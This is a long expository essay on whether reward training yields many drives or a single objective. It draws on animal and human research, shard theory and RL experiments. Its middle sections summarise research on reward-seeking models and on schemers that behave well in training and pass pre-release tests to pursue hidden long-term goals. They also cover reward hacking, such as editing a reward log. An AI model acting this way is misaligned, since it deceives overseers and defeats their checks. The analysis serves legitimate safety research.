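Engineers already speed up learning by adding bonuses called *shaping rewards*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to design them so that the best policy stays the same. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score for how promising a state looks. Over a whole life these bonuses cancel out, leaving only the score of the starting state, which no action can change. This is a drawback for the worm-eater, because the policy that looks best to it under the worm-only reward is the one that gets it stuck. It needs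 a reward that permanently changes which policy looks best.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) then varied the agent's limits. They let it see the worm and changed how many steps ahead it could plan, from none to nine. The farthest worm was eight steps away. For each planning depth, they searched again for the best mixture of rewards for eating and novelty.

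With no planning, the agent acted at random and its reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of planning, the worm-only reward already produced the best possible behaviour. In between, the mixed reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning would have. For a planner that compares every sequence of this agent's five actions, two extra steps mean 25 times as many sequences. So a proxy reward is most useful to an agent that can plan well enough to act on its reward but not well enough to reach the true objective unaided.

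Sorg and colleagues also tried agents with other limits. One grid had a dark room in the middle where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. It kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. Another had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm, which its map had no means of representing. In both grids the best reward included a penalty for places where the map made mistakes, so the agent walked round them. The table gives worms per 10,000 steps:

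| Agent's limit | Reward for worms only | Best internal reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't see distant worms or remember where it looked | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| can't tell squares apart in the dark room | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| can't represent the effect of the fan | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the top row, the comparison agent remembers which corridors it has checked. In the other two rows, it is the best agent that avoids the trouble spot. A proxy reward closed most of the gap in each case, but the agent with memory still did much better than the one that used a proxy reward in place of memory.

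The rewards also carried over between worlds. An agent with the reward tuned for the dark room collected 782 worms in the grid with the fan, nearly as many as an agent with the reward tuned for that grid. In a task that the researchers hadn't designed, where a learner swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, adding the height of the tip to the reward sped up learning at every level of detail except the coarsest.

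Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward, and that the benefit shrinks as agents become more capable. The depth experiment fits this, though it is one small grid. A proxy that suits one level of ability could also be a poor guide at another, a danger they did not test. If an agent kept the worm-eater's reward but gained clear sight and unlimited planning, novelty would still carry nearly seven times the weight of eating, so the agent might use its new abilities to explore the grid.

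These experiments have another weakness as evidence about evolution. The researchers chose reward ingredients, such as novelty and map errors, that they expected to help with each of the learner's limits, so the search only had to find the proportions.

### Evolved evaluations and built-in appraisals

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman had already left more of this work to evolution. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and each had two small neural networks. An action network chose the creature's moves and changed during its life. An inherited evaluation network, fixed for life, scored the current situation. The change in this score from one step to the next served as the reward for learning. Because the evaluation network scored whole situations, it was closer to an inherited value function than to an inherited taste for sweetness. Nobody had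 to write down a fitness function, because creatures with unhelpful evaluations died.

The original study reported that creatures with both learning and evolution outlived the rest, but it gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each type of creature in 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps:

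| Creatures | Average steps before the population died out |
|---|---|
| learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| learning only | 1,015 |
| fixed random networks | 905 |
| random walk | 864 |
| evolution only | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning performed best, but evolution added only about 6 per cent to what learning achieved alone. Replacing the networks with short lists of soft if–then rules added 202 steps, more than three times the gain from evolution. A longer trial might have given evolution more opportunity to improve the evaluations. The result modestly supports the idea that inherited evaluations help learners survive.

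Bailey (2024) lets the reward change faster in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*. Creatures inherit from their mothers a weight for each component of their reward and an expectation of how much it will bring. They update these weights and expectations from experience and pass the updated versions to their offspring. Without anyone intervening, populations gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarding at first. The method is efficient partly because offspring inherit what their mothers learned, whereas animals' genes do not record what they learned about food.

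*A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) describes a model that adds appraisals to Soar, a general software architecture for simulating thought. Sotala reports an experiment in which Marinier and Laird gave a reinforcement learner in a toy environment simple emotions based on appraisals. It learned faster than a standard learner, which got feedback only on reaching its goal, while the emotional learner got frequent feedback from appraising its progress. Marinier's dissertation, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, extended the approach to setting the learning and exploration rates automatically.

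This supports the view of emotion as a quick estimate of value, because an appraisal can estimate the value of progress on a whole task, much as the thirst penalty did for a drink. But an appraisal of progress already contains information about what counts as progress. The researchers supplied the appraisals, so the experiment shows that good appraisals help a learner, but not how a learner would acquire them.

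### Who chooses the reward?

In the experiments by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues, a search outside the agent chooses r, and it takes a lot of computation. Running one lifetime with each of the 3,240 hungry–thirsty rewards would take 243 million steps, and the researchers repeated the search across environments and learning settings. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the early results "weak mitigation" of limited computation. Those results show that helpful reward functions exist, but they don't count the computation needed to find one. Other searches can take less computation. Barto (2010) started from a random reward function, calculated how small changes to it would affect fitness, and followed the gradient to high-performing rewards in both the hungry–thirsty world and the boxes world.

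That last method resembles the training of a neural network, but Barto's gradient changes the reward function, which the agent then learns from. When a company trains a network to write software, it fixes the reward, and the gradient changes the network. The equation for r⋆ doesn't predict what such a network will come to pursue. The company might be able to use it to choose a reward, since rewarding tidy intermediate steps could produce better programs than rewarding finished programs.

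Evolution favours built-in rewards for a reason that may not apply to training. Genes can't encode where a newborn animal will find water, so the animal has to inherit some way of recognising good outcomes and learn the rest. Training can encode the solution to a familiar task directly in a network's weights. The network might then store what to do in each situation, as the robot with two preference numbers did, without anything that works like an internal reward.

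The framework applies more directly to a network that plans or learns as it runs. If such a network has too little computation to work out how each choice affects its final score, it could score higher by pursuing more immediate goals than by pursuing the score itself. Training would then select among internal objectives by their results, as evolution does. Showing that gradient descent tends to produce such networks would require a separate argument.

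Even then, r⋆ is a single function. The hungry–thirsty agent weighs thirst against hunger on one scale and learns one set of Q values from the total. This fits a single objective with several parts as well as it fits several separate drives.

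## Does training by gradient descent favour many drives or one objective?

Companies train language models by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the network in the direction that improves the score. The goals the network acquires depend on what those nudges strengthen.

### What a single update strengthens

The robot in the corridor had one preference number for each action. In a network, many computations contribute to each preference, and most of them are active only in some situations. The basic *policy-gradient* rule changes each weight w by

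Δw = α × (G − b) × ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂w

Here α is the step size, G is the *return* (the discounted total of the rewards that follow the action), b is the average return, and π(a|s) is the probability the network gave action a in situation s. The last factor measures how much a slightly larger w would have raised the logarithm of that probability. It is zero for a weight that had no influence on the action, so that weight does not change.

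Suppose a tidying robot can either reach for something or not. One of its computations responds to litter, another to blue walls and a third to stairs. Each one, when active, adds its weight to the preference for reaching. All three weights start at zero, so the robot reaches half the time. In a blue room with litter on the floor, it reaches and gets a reward of 10, compared with its average of 6. With a step size of 0.1, the weights for litter and blue walls both rise by 0.1 × (10 − 6) × 0.5 = 0.2, and the weight for stairs doesn't change. The robot will now reach about 60 per cent of the time in that room, and 55 per cent of the time in a blue room with nothing to pick up.

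If the robot enters a blue room without litter and earns nothing, the weight for blue walls falls by 0.1 × 6 × 0.45 = 0.27, which more than undoes the mistake. But if it never enters such a room, nothing corrects the mistake. The update strengthens every active computation that pushed towards the rewarded action, even if it had nothing to do with the reward.

Credit is also coarse in time. Companies usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an attempt, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that this makes the return the same for every step. A clever line of code and a pointless comment in the same successful program receive equal credit. It becomes clear that the comment made no difference only over many attempts.

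Training can also only reinforce behaviour that the network tries. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. A network might also try a crude hack early, be penalised, and never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a network learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first. Comparing final scores would not show why a network ended up with one well-rewarded motive and not another.

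### Juice, lollipops and shards

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on this kind of learning. Their main example is a baby who happens to get some juice in its mouth. The sweetness triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as one that makes the baby reach for a juice pouch it can see. Later rewards strengthen computations that make the baby move around in search of the pouch, and then ones that predict where the pouch might be.

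The result is a *shard*, a set of computations that steers the baby towards juice in certain contexts. It need not represent reward or the calories that made sweetness worth rewarding. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and a friendship shard begins to form.

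David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) explains why this should produce many shards. The brain's built-in reward circuits can detect only simple things, so they must assign credit crudely. They might, for example, strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds, including all of the many computations involved in finding a lollipop. Over time, almost anything the child can represent gains some influence if it brings a little extra reward. Random twitches are strengthened too, but they come before bad outcomes as often as good ones, so most fade.

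Simple shards can also combine. If a baby's crying brings a lollipop within the baby's reach, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

The calculation with the blue walls supports this account because it shows that proxies accumulate easily, but it also limits the account because proxies last only until experience separates them from what earns the reward. A learner with varied experience should lose its worst proxies and keep the ones that nearly always work. Udell also admits that a crude built-in rule doesn't explain how adults get better at working out which of their past actions caused a bad result, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment.

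*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with psychological research on learning. It finds that the theory fits well with conditioning, in which people and animals come to respond to whatever accompanied a reward, but less well with deliberate control. A person who has learned to reach for juice can remember that the juice belongs to a colleague, and stop. The same person may keep to a diet for weeks and then give in, so neither conditioning nor deliberate control reliably determines what people do.

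### Why reward might not become the goal

Turner concluded from this account that reward shapes an artificial agent by strengthening some computations over others, and that people are wrong to assume the agent will therefore come to want reward.

He first argues that an update strengthens only the thoughts the learner was having. Someone who goes out for pizza might be thinking that it will be fun to see friends and that the shop is nearby. The taste of the pizza strengthens those thoughts. It would strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person was thinking it.

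He also denies that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward, since selection for fitness did not produce animals that pursue fitness. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, as with the red doors in Hubinger's mazes, training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for pursuing reward.

Mathematical proofs that certain reinforcement learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward assume that the learner keeps trying everything. Turner points out that such a learner would inevitably end up taking cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough, even if it had to cross the world to get it. By contrast, Udell observes that most people who know what heroin does to the brain's reward circuits avoid it, because they foresee that it would crowd out everything else they care about. Turner similarly expects a clever tidying robot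 to leave its own reward button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer tidies.

These arguments show that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. The argument about red objects shows that training favours neither seeking reward nor seeking the things that accompany it over the other. The button argument assumes that the robot already cares about tidying and can foresee how it would change.

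Turner has since weakened the argument from the update. In 2025 he added that he had not understood in 2022 how *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would affect the outcome. A pretrained model can already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training may well strengthen them. He had also allowed from the start that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking, because solving mazes and writing sonnets would both strengthen thoughts about reward, while only writing sonnets would strengthen a habit specific to sonnets.

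### Are a few goals more compact than many heuristics?

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, argued that training selects for compact solutions as well as for high reward. He thought Turner's picture of many situation-specific computations left out this selection for compactness, which he considered important.

If a solution needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take any values without spoiling it. A solution that needs fewer weights therefore exists in more versions, and training is more likely to find one of them. If each weight could only be on or off, for example, a solution that needs 20 fewer weights than another would have 2²⁰ times as many versions, or about a million.

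A network that learns a separate rule for each situation uses up weights quickly. If each rule takes 100 weights, and a general problem-solver together with its goal takes 1,000, the problem-solver is more compact once the network needs more than ten rules. Wentworth guessed that a few tens of simple built-in proxies generate all human values, and that a trained network would probably have fewer. He expected the network to contain one or a handful of general routines that could work out how to achieve any goal they were given.

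Turner replied that an agent searching at every moment for the best way to meet one fixed objective would constantly run out of time, except in tiny mazes. It would do better to store the results of earlier thinking and spend its computation on something else. A network also has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them only once for each output, so a long search may not fit. The same concern about limited computation led Huys to propose that emotions limit what people think about. Turner also noted that humans, the only clear example of general intelligence at the time, do not search for the best way to meet a simple objective in every situation.

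Wentworth and Turner then resolved part of their disagreement. Wentworth explained that he did not mean exhaustive search, and that his general problem-solver would rely on stored solutions and rules of thumb. Turner replied that he had roughly this in mind.

The question of where the goals come from remained. Another participant in the discussion argued that compactness does not require a fixed goal. A network can save space by storing a general method for making plans, and it could do the same by storing a general method for choosing goals to suit the situation. It would then still pursue different things in different contexts. So compactness is a good argument against a network learning a long list of unrelated rules, but not against it learning drives that share most of their machinery.

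Its central assumption is also uncertain. Gradient descent tends to settle on solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. One critic argued that these solutions may be varied bundles of heuristics instead of short, elegant programs. A participant sympathetic to Wentworth's view said he knew of no explicit evidence that search with a simple objective takes up less of a network than a bundle of heuristics does.

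Turner's point about layers is weaker for models that write out their reasoning. Each written word becomes input for another pass through the network, so the model can carry out a long calculation. The drawback of a general objective is then the time that calculation takes.

### Three kinds of motive that earn full reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, approaches the problem through the consequences of a network's behaviour. It asks whether a given motive leads the network to do things that cause training to keep that motive. For the coding network, the chain of causes runs like this:

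the network's actions → tests passed and the reward model's score → reward → influence on behaviour in deployment → long-term consequences

*Deployment* is the period when people use the finished system. A system can be motivated to reach any point along the chain, and Mallen and Shlegeris sort the most successful motives by that point. A *fitness-seeker* pursues influence in deployment or something that directly leads to it, such as reward, so a reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker. A *schemer* pursues something that comes after deployment and behaves well in training to get it. A system with a mixture of drives pursues things that come before reward.

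| | Fitness-seeker | Schemer | Mixture of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the coding network | high reward on this attempt | as many paperclips as possible in the distant future | passing tests, pleasing the reward model |
| Reasoning needed before acting | some | most | least |
| Guidance on an unfamiliar kind of task | yes | yes | little |

Training can also strengthen a motive for something that has no effect on training, such as a high reward figure in a log file. As long as the network can raise that figure only by writing good code, the motive leads it to write good code, and training strengthens the motive. If the network learns to edit the log file, the motive no longer leads to reward. How good a proxy is can therefore depend on what the network can do.

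Fitness-seekers can differ in ways that ordinary training doesn't reveal. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a system that wants lasting influence refuses. Redwood Research also describes a system that cares only about the return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, this system acts exactly like one that cares about the whole attempt.

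Mallen and Shlegeris mention the case closest to the science of emotion only in a footnote. A network might pursue some internal signal that training had tied to reward, much as people pursue happiness. It would usually behave like a fitness-seeker, but it would choose to enter a machine that supplied the signal without the events that normally cause it. This resembles Shenhav's picture of people, in which many attractions act through one scale of feeling.

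All three kinds of motive can earn full reward, so which one training favours depends on other considerations. Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers, because one motive covers every task. Schemers have an advantage over fitness-seekers in number, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to behave well in training. Speed favours mixtures, because a drive to close brackets leads directly to closing the bracket, while a schemer that wants paperclips first has to work out that closing the bracket helps it to be deployed and that deployment helps with paperclips.

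Schemers are also at a disadvantage because they need some computation that amounts to "pursue reward only while this serves the long-term goal". Redwood Research suggests that if training never includes an occasion to stop pursuing reward, that computation might degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker. The same could happen to any part of a motive that training never exercises.

The variety of training tasks probably matters most in determining whether a network acquires many drives or one. A network has no drive suited to an unfamiliar kind of task, but it may be able to work out what would earn reward. If this succeeds, the update strengthens the general motive to earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising each text. But a company might use only a few kinds of reward, such as test cases and one reward model,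 in which case one drive for each would be enough.

Companies stop training networks before they reach the highest possible reward, so the result need not be perfect. A network could mostly follow its instructions, as its developers intended, and have a few minor drives that earn extra reward where following instructions doesn't earn full reward. Companies also test systems before release and retrain those that misbehave. This should remove the more obvious unwanted drives, but it could favour a schemer that behaves well in order to pass the tests.

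The model has acknowledged gaps. A diagram of causes and effects won't predict the outcome if each change to a network depends heavily on the changes before it. The model also leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

### How variety and thinking time pull in opposite directions

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns the argument about variety into equations. It divides a network's attempts at a task into those in which the network reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward is then

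R = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₂

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s₁ is the average reward on those attempts, and s₂, the "local skill", is the average reward on the others. Both skills improve with practice. Training pushes p upwards with a strength of p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂), and pushes the local skill upwards with a strength of (1 − p)s₂(1 − s₂).

Suppose the network seeks reward on 1 per cent of its attempts (p = 0.01), and succeeds more often when it does (s₁ = 0.6) than when it relies on the local skill (s₂ = 0.4). The push towards more reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The push on the local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, 120 times as strong. The local skill is likely to catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common, and after that nothing pushes p upwards.

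Now suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and that a greater inclination to seek reward on one carries over fully to the rest, while local skills don't carry over at all. The push towards reward-seeking becomes 100 times stronger, about 0.2, and the two pushes are nearly equal. This is why *Physics of RL* predicts more reward-seeking from more varied training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed, with each tenfold drop in the initial tendency multiplying the number of environments required by roughly the same factor. *Physics of RL* found a similar pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in how closely they resembled one another.

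On a single task, reward-seeking can beat the local skill if it starts well ahead and the local skill catches up slowly, or if it starts behind but improves fast enough to overtake. A starting advantage seems most plausible when the grader rewards something that the instructions don't mention, such as passing a faulty test. When the task is clear and the grader is fair, a model that thinks about the grader gains little over one that thinks only about the task.

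The result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked in real training. The equations assume that reward-seeking is all or nothing, and that getting better at the task itself does not improve the reward-seeking attempts. The second assumption is probably wrong, because a network that seeks reward for its code still has to know how to write code. Correcting it would make reward-seeking win more easily. The main omission in *Physics of RL* is any penalty for long reasoning, which would make reward-seeking win less easily. A commenter asked for a version that includes such penalties.

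An example with invented numbers shows what such a disadvantage could do. On each of five kinds of task, a network succeeds 100 times by using a narrow heuristic for that kind of task and 100 times by using a general pattern of reasoning about what will earn reward. Each success earns a reward of 1 and strengthens whatever produced it in proportion to how far that reward exceeds the average. Each narrow heuristic has produced 100 successes, and the general pattern has produced 500. For simplicity, the example ignores failures and assumes that the strengthening of the general pattern adds up across tasks.

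| | Each narrow heuristic | General reward-seeking pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, average reward 0.5, thinking is free | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 500 × 0.5 = 250 |
| Early in training, average reward 0.5, thinking costs 0.1 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 500 × 0.4 = 200 |
| Late in training, every attempt succeeds, thinking costs 0.1 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 500 × (−0.05) = −25 |

Early on, training strengthens the general pattern far more than any heuristic, even with a penalty for thinking. Late in training, every attempt succeeds. Half the attempts use a heuristic and earn 1, and half use the general pattern and earn 0.9 after the penalty. The average is 0.95, so every use of the general pattern earns less than average and training weakens it. Because the pattern is used in all five tasks, all five now weaken it, just as all five strengthened it earlier.

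A new kind of task can reverse this again. If the average reward on the new task is only 0.1, 100 successes from the general pattern strengthen it by 100 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80, more than it lost on the five familiar tasks. So a network that trains on a fixed set of tasks for a long time should come to rely on narrow heuristics, while one that constantly faces new tasks should keep using a general motive. Today's large models train on very many tasks, but they also train heavily on many of them, and we can't tell from these numbers which effect is larger.

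A network could also combine fast heuristics with a single objective. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that a fitness-seeker can use heuristics on familiar tasks and still act on its general aim when something unusual happens. Until then, its behaviour would look like a mixture of drives.

### How far evolution is a guide

Much of the appeal of the prediction that reinforcement learners will acquire many drives comes from the fact that animals have many. The two explanations for why evolution gave animals many drives, rather than a single drive for fitness, have different implications for machines.

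The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have directed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Pope and Turner make the related point that genes have no direct way to connect fear to the idea of death, because a child learns that idea and the genes can't determine in advance where in the brain it will form. Genes can only build simple reward circuits and leave the rest to learning.

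A language model, by contrast, already has concepts of reward, helpfulness and honesty from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, and gradient descent can adjust every weight that those concepts depend on. Carlsmith argues that this makes human-like concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, but accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. The same reasoning applies to reward. Having these concepts early therefore makes a model less likely to acquire a collection of crude proxies, but doesn't settle whether it will instead want to be helpful or want a high score. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange to anyone who fully understood them.

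The other explanation is that separate drives save reasoning. Even if Hubinger's imagined child had the concept of fitness, it would need just as much reasoning to conclude that it should avoid stubbing its toe. This explanation applies much better to machines, but the reward at the end of a coding task comes far sooner than grandchildren do, so drives may save much less reasoning there.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory is also wrong about humans, because it treats them as nearly blank slates who inherit a few crude reward circuits and learn everything else. He cites studies of *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Miller says that political values are about 40 per cent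 heritable, and that moral and religious values are heritable too. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He thinks it should fall with age if genes only set up a simple system at birth and experience does the rest.

He also rejects the argument about learned concepts. Genes vary, and those that happen to build more useful brains spread, as happened with spines and retinas. This process doesn't require genes to locate anything in a finished brain.

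Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half of the variation in human values. The genes for reward circuits can differ between people, and those circuits influence learning throughout life. He compared this to an artificial agent, which acts at random at first and increasingly reflects its reward function as training proceeds. On that view, shard theory should predict rising heritability.

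This is a good answer to the heritability figures, because heritability measures how much genes matter, not how they work. A gene could make someone more religious by building a specific disposition or by making company slightly more rewarding. But this answer doesn't address Miller's broader complaint that shard theorists pay little attention to what particular drives evolved to do. LeDoux's survival circuits, with their ready-made defensive responses, are some reason to think Miller is right about at least part of the brain.

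To the extent that people have many drives because they inherited them, they are not an example of a learner that acquired many drives from reward alone. Human drives are therefore weaker evidence about what reward does to a network that starts from random weights and has no such inheritance.

Language models, however, start reinforcement learning with a sort of inheritance, which is whatever they picked up from human writing. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* argues that people, too, get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from watching and listening to others rather than from their own rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris think that pretraining still substantially influences how current models behave after reinforcement learning, and they expect that influence to shrink as companies do more reinforcement learning. A drive in a finished language model may therefore predate reinforcement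 learning, so researchers have to compare the model before and after that training to find out what reward added.

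## How would several drives be arranged, and what happens when they conflict?

An animal can be hungry and thirsty at once, but it can only go one way. Suppose it comes to a fork with three paths. One leads to plenty of food, one to plenty of water, and the middle one to some of each. Hunger and thirst give each path a score:

| Path | Hunger | Thirst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (food) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
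| Middle (some of both) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Right (water) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the two drives share a common scale, the animal adds up the scores and takes the middle path. If the strongest drive alone determines the action, the animal goes left. If context determines which drives are active, the sound of a stream might switch on thirst alone, and the animal goes right. A growl from the bushes might set off fear, which suppresses both hunger and thirst and sends the animal back the way it came. The same drives can produce four different actions, depending on how they are arranged.

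### Switching, competing and coordinating

Shards are supposed to switch on and off by context, which prevents many conflicts because two drives that are never active together can't clash. But contexts overlap. A tidying robot with a drive to pick up litter and a drive to keep away from stairs will sooner or later find litter on the stairs, which will activate both drives.

One solution is for the strongest drive to take over completely. In the comments on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a blog post about how brains change what they pursue, a reader notes that if one drive favours turning left at a junction and another favours turning right, averaging the two movements would send the car straight ahead. The reader suggests that each drive should support a whole plan, and the brain should pick one and stick to it. Another reader adds that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures,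 probably do this by letting one movement plan through and suppressing the ones that narrowly lost.

Adding up scores also avoids the driver's problem if the drives score complete plans, because both drives would give driving straight on a low score. The drawback of winner-takes-all is that the losing drive has no influence, so the animal at the fork never takes the middle path.

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, think the mind contains many specialised programs and that emotions evolved to coordinate them. Sleeping and fleeing from a predator need opposite actions and bodily states, so something has to switch off sleep when a lion appears. Escape also needs many changes at once. In their example, a person alone at night notices signs of a stalker. Creaks and rustles become easier to hear. Hunger, thirst and pain fade, and practising a new skill no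 longer seems rewarding. The person remembers a tree they once climbed and notices a closet to hide in. Blood leaves the digestive system, and the heart speeds up for running or slows down for freezing.

Fear also makes the person react to weaker evidence. Suppose running away does 1 unit of harm and being caught does 500. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 500, so nearly all sensible escapes will be responses to false alarms.

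Cosmides and Tooby expect such a coordinating program to evolve only for situations that kept recurring, had recognisable signs, made mistakes harmful and were too much for the separate programs to handle alone. Sznycer et al. (2017), in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, would count one fear program with two detectors if a predator and a threat to a relationship both put attention, memory and the body into the same configuration. This is a sensible rule for counting drives too, since one drive may have dozens of triggers.

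Most of this is inferred from what our ancestors' problems required, and LeDoux's doubts about dedicated emotion circuits apply to it. It also concerns programs that evolution built. By the same logic, training would produce a coordinating state in a network only if the training tasks repeatedly included situations that required many changes at once. Long tasks with repeated failures might qualify, since a network may then need to check its assumptions, change its approach and decide whether to give up.

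### Reward as progress towards a set point

A common scale needs an exchange rate between food and water. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive one from the body's needs. Each variable that the body regulates, such as blood glucose or temperature, has a *set point*, its ideal level. The animal's overall distance from its set points is

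D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h₁ is the current level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants. Reward is the fall in this distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", but it is one number for the whole animal, unlike hunger or thirst.

When n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water is then √(9 + 16) = 5 from its set point. Drinking one unit of water would reduce the distance to √(9 + 9) = 4.24, a reward of 0.76. Eating one unit of food would reduce it to √(4 + 16) = 4.47, a reward of 0.53. After drinking the water, the animal is 3 units short of each, and a unit of either would bring the same reward.

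With straight-line distance, a unit of water is worth exactly 1 to an animal that lacks only water, whether the animal is parched or nearly satisfied. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a unit of water is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal that is 4 units short, and 1 to an animal that is 1 unit short. With these values, thirst also makes food less rewarding, as it does in real animals. To an animal 3 units short of food, one unit of food is worth 5 if it has enough water, but only 1.9 if it is also 4 units short of water.

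Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal's reward at each step is the reduction in its distance from a set point, maximising the discounted sum of rewards also minimises the discounted sum of distances. The proof requires discounting because, without it, gains and losses cancel, as they do with Ng's shaping bonuses, and only the start and end points matter. An animal that goes straight from a distance of 5 to 0 collects a reward of 5. One that strays from 5 to 9, stays there for a step and then returns to 0 also collects −4 + 0 + 9 = 5, although the detour might have killed it. With a discount rate of 0.9, the detour's total falls to −4 + 0 + 0.81 × 9 = 3.3. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason animals discount future rewards.

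The theory also explains how animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in response to the cue. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because it kept them closer to the set point. The animals learned this response during their lives, although evolution supplied the set point.

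If the theory is right, hunger and thirst are parts of one objective. The theory works well for food, water and temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. The set points for curiosity and ambition are less obvious, and the theory does little to explain how such drives would fit on the same scale.

### How salt becomes attractive

The salt-deprived rats show how quickly an animal's exchange rate can change. When a rat has enough salt, an extra unit takes it further from its set point, so the reward is −1 in the simplest version of the formula. When the rat is 3 units short, the same unit gives a reward of +1. The same formula gives both values, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to how dopamine responses vary with an animal's need for salt.

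However, the formula gives the reward for salt once the rat has swallowed it, and the rats wanted the salt before they had tasted it while deprived. Keramati and Gutkin's learner stores values for combinations of bodily state and outside situation. If it had never been short of salt, it would have no stored values for combinations that include a salt shortage, so it would have to try the salt while deprived before it wanted it.

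*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* proposes a way round this. The brain could store a separate value for each kind of reward and combine them according to current needs:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Suppose a rat has learned that a spout delivers water and a lot of salt, and has stored a value of 3 for the water and 8 for the salt. Water has a weight of 1. Salt normally has a weight of −1, which makes the spout worth 3 − 8 = −5. When the rat runs short of salt, salt's weight changes to +1 and the spout becomes worth 3 + 8 = 11, without any planning or new experience of the spout. The calculation is exact only while the rat's policy stays the same, since each stored value depends on what the rat does next.

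A reader objected that the rats might instead imagine the salt and how it would feel, which would be model-based valuation. The post's author replied that the result fits both explanations, but that such a basic response probably doesn't need planning. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* notes that the salt result also seems to contradict experiments on *incentive learning*, in which an animal doesn't work harder for a food in a new bodily state until it has eaten the food in that state. So an animal can revalue some things immediately, but apparently not everything, or not for every kind of action.

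An animal that stores value separately for salt, water and sugar has something like separate drives, even if it adds the values up before it acts. An observer who saw the animal only when its needs were steady would see a single set of preferences. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* expresses the hope that engineers could build artificial agents with similar weights, so that people could adjust what an agent pursues without retraining it, but the post describes the evidence for large systems as speculative.

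### Stuck between approach and avoidance

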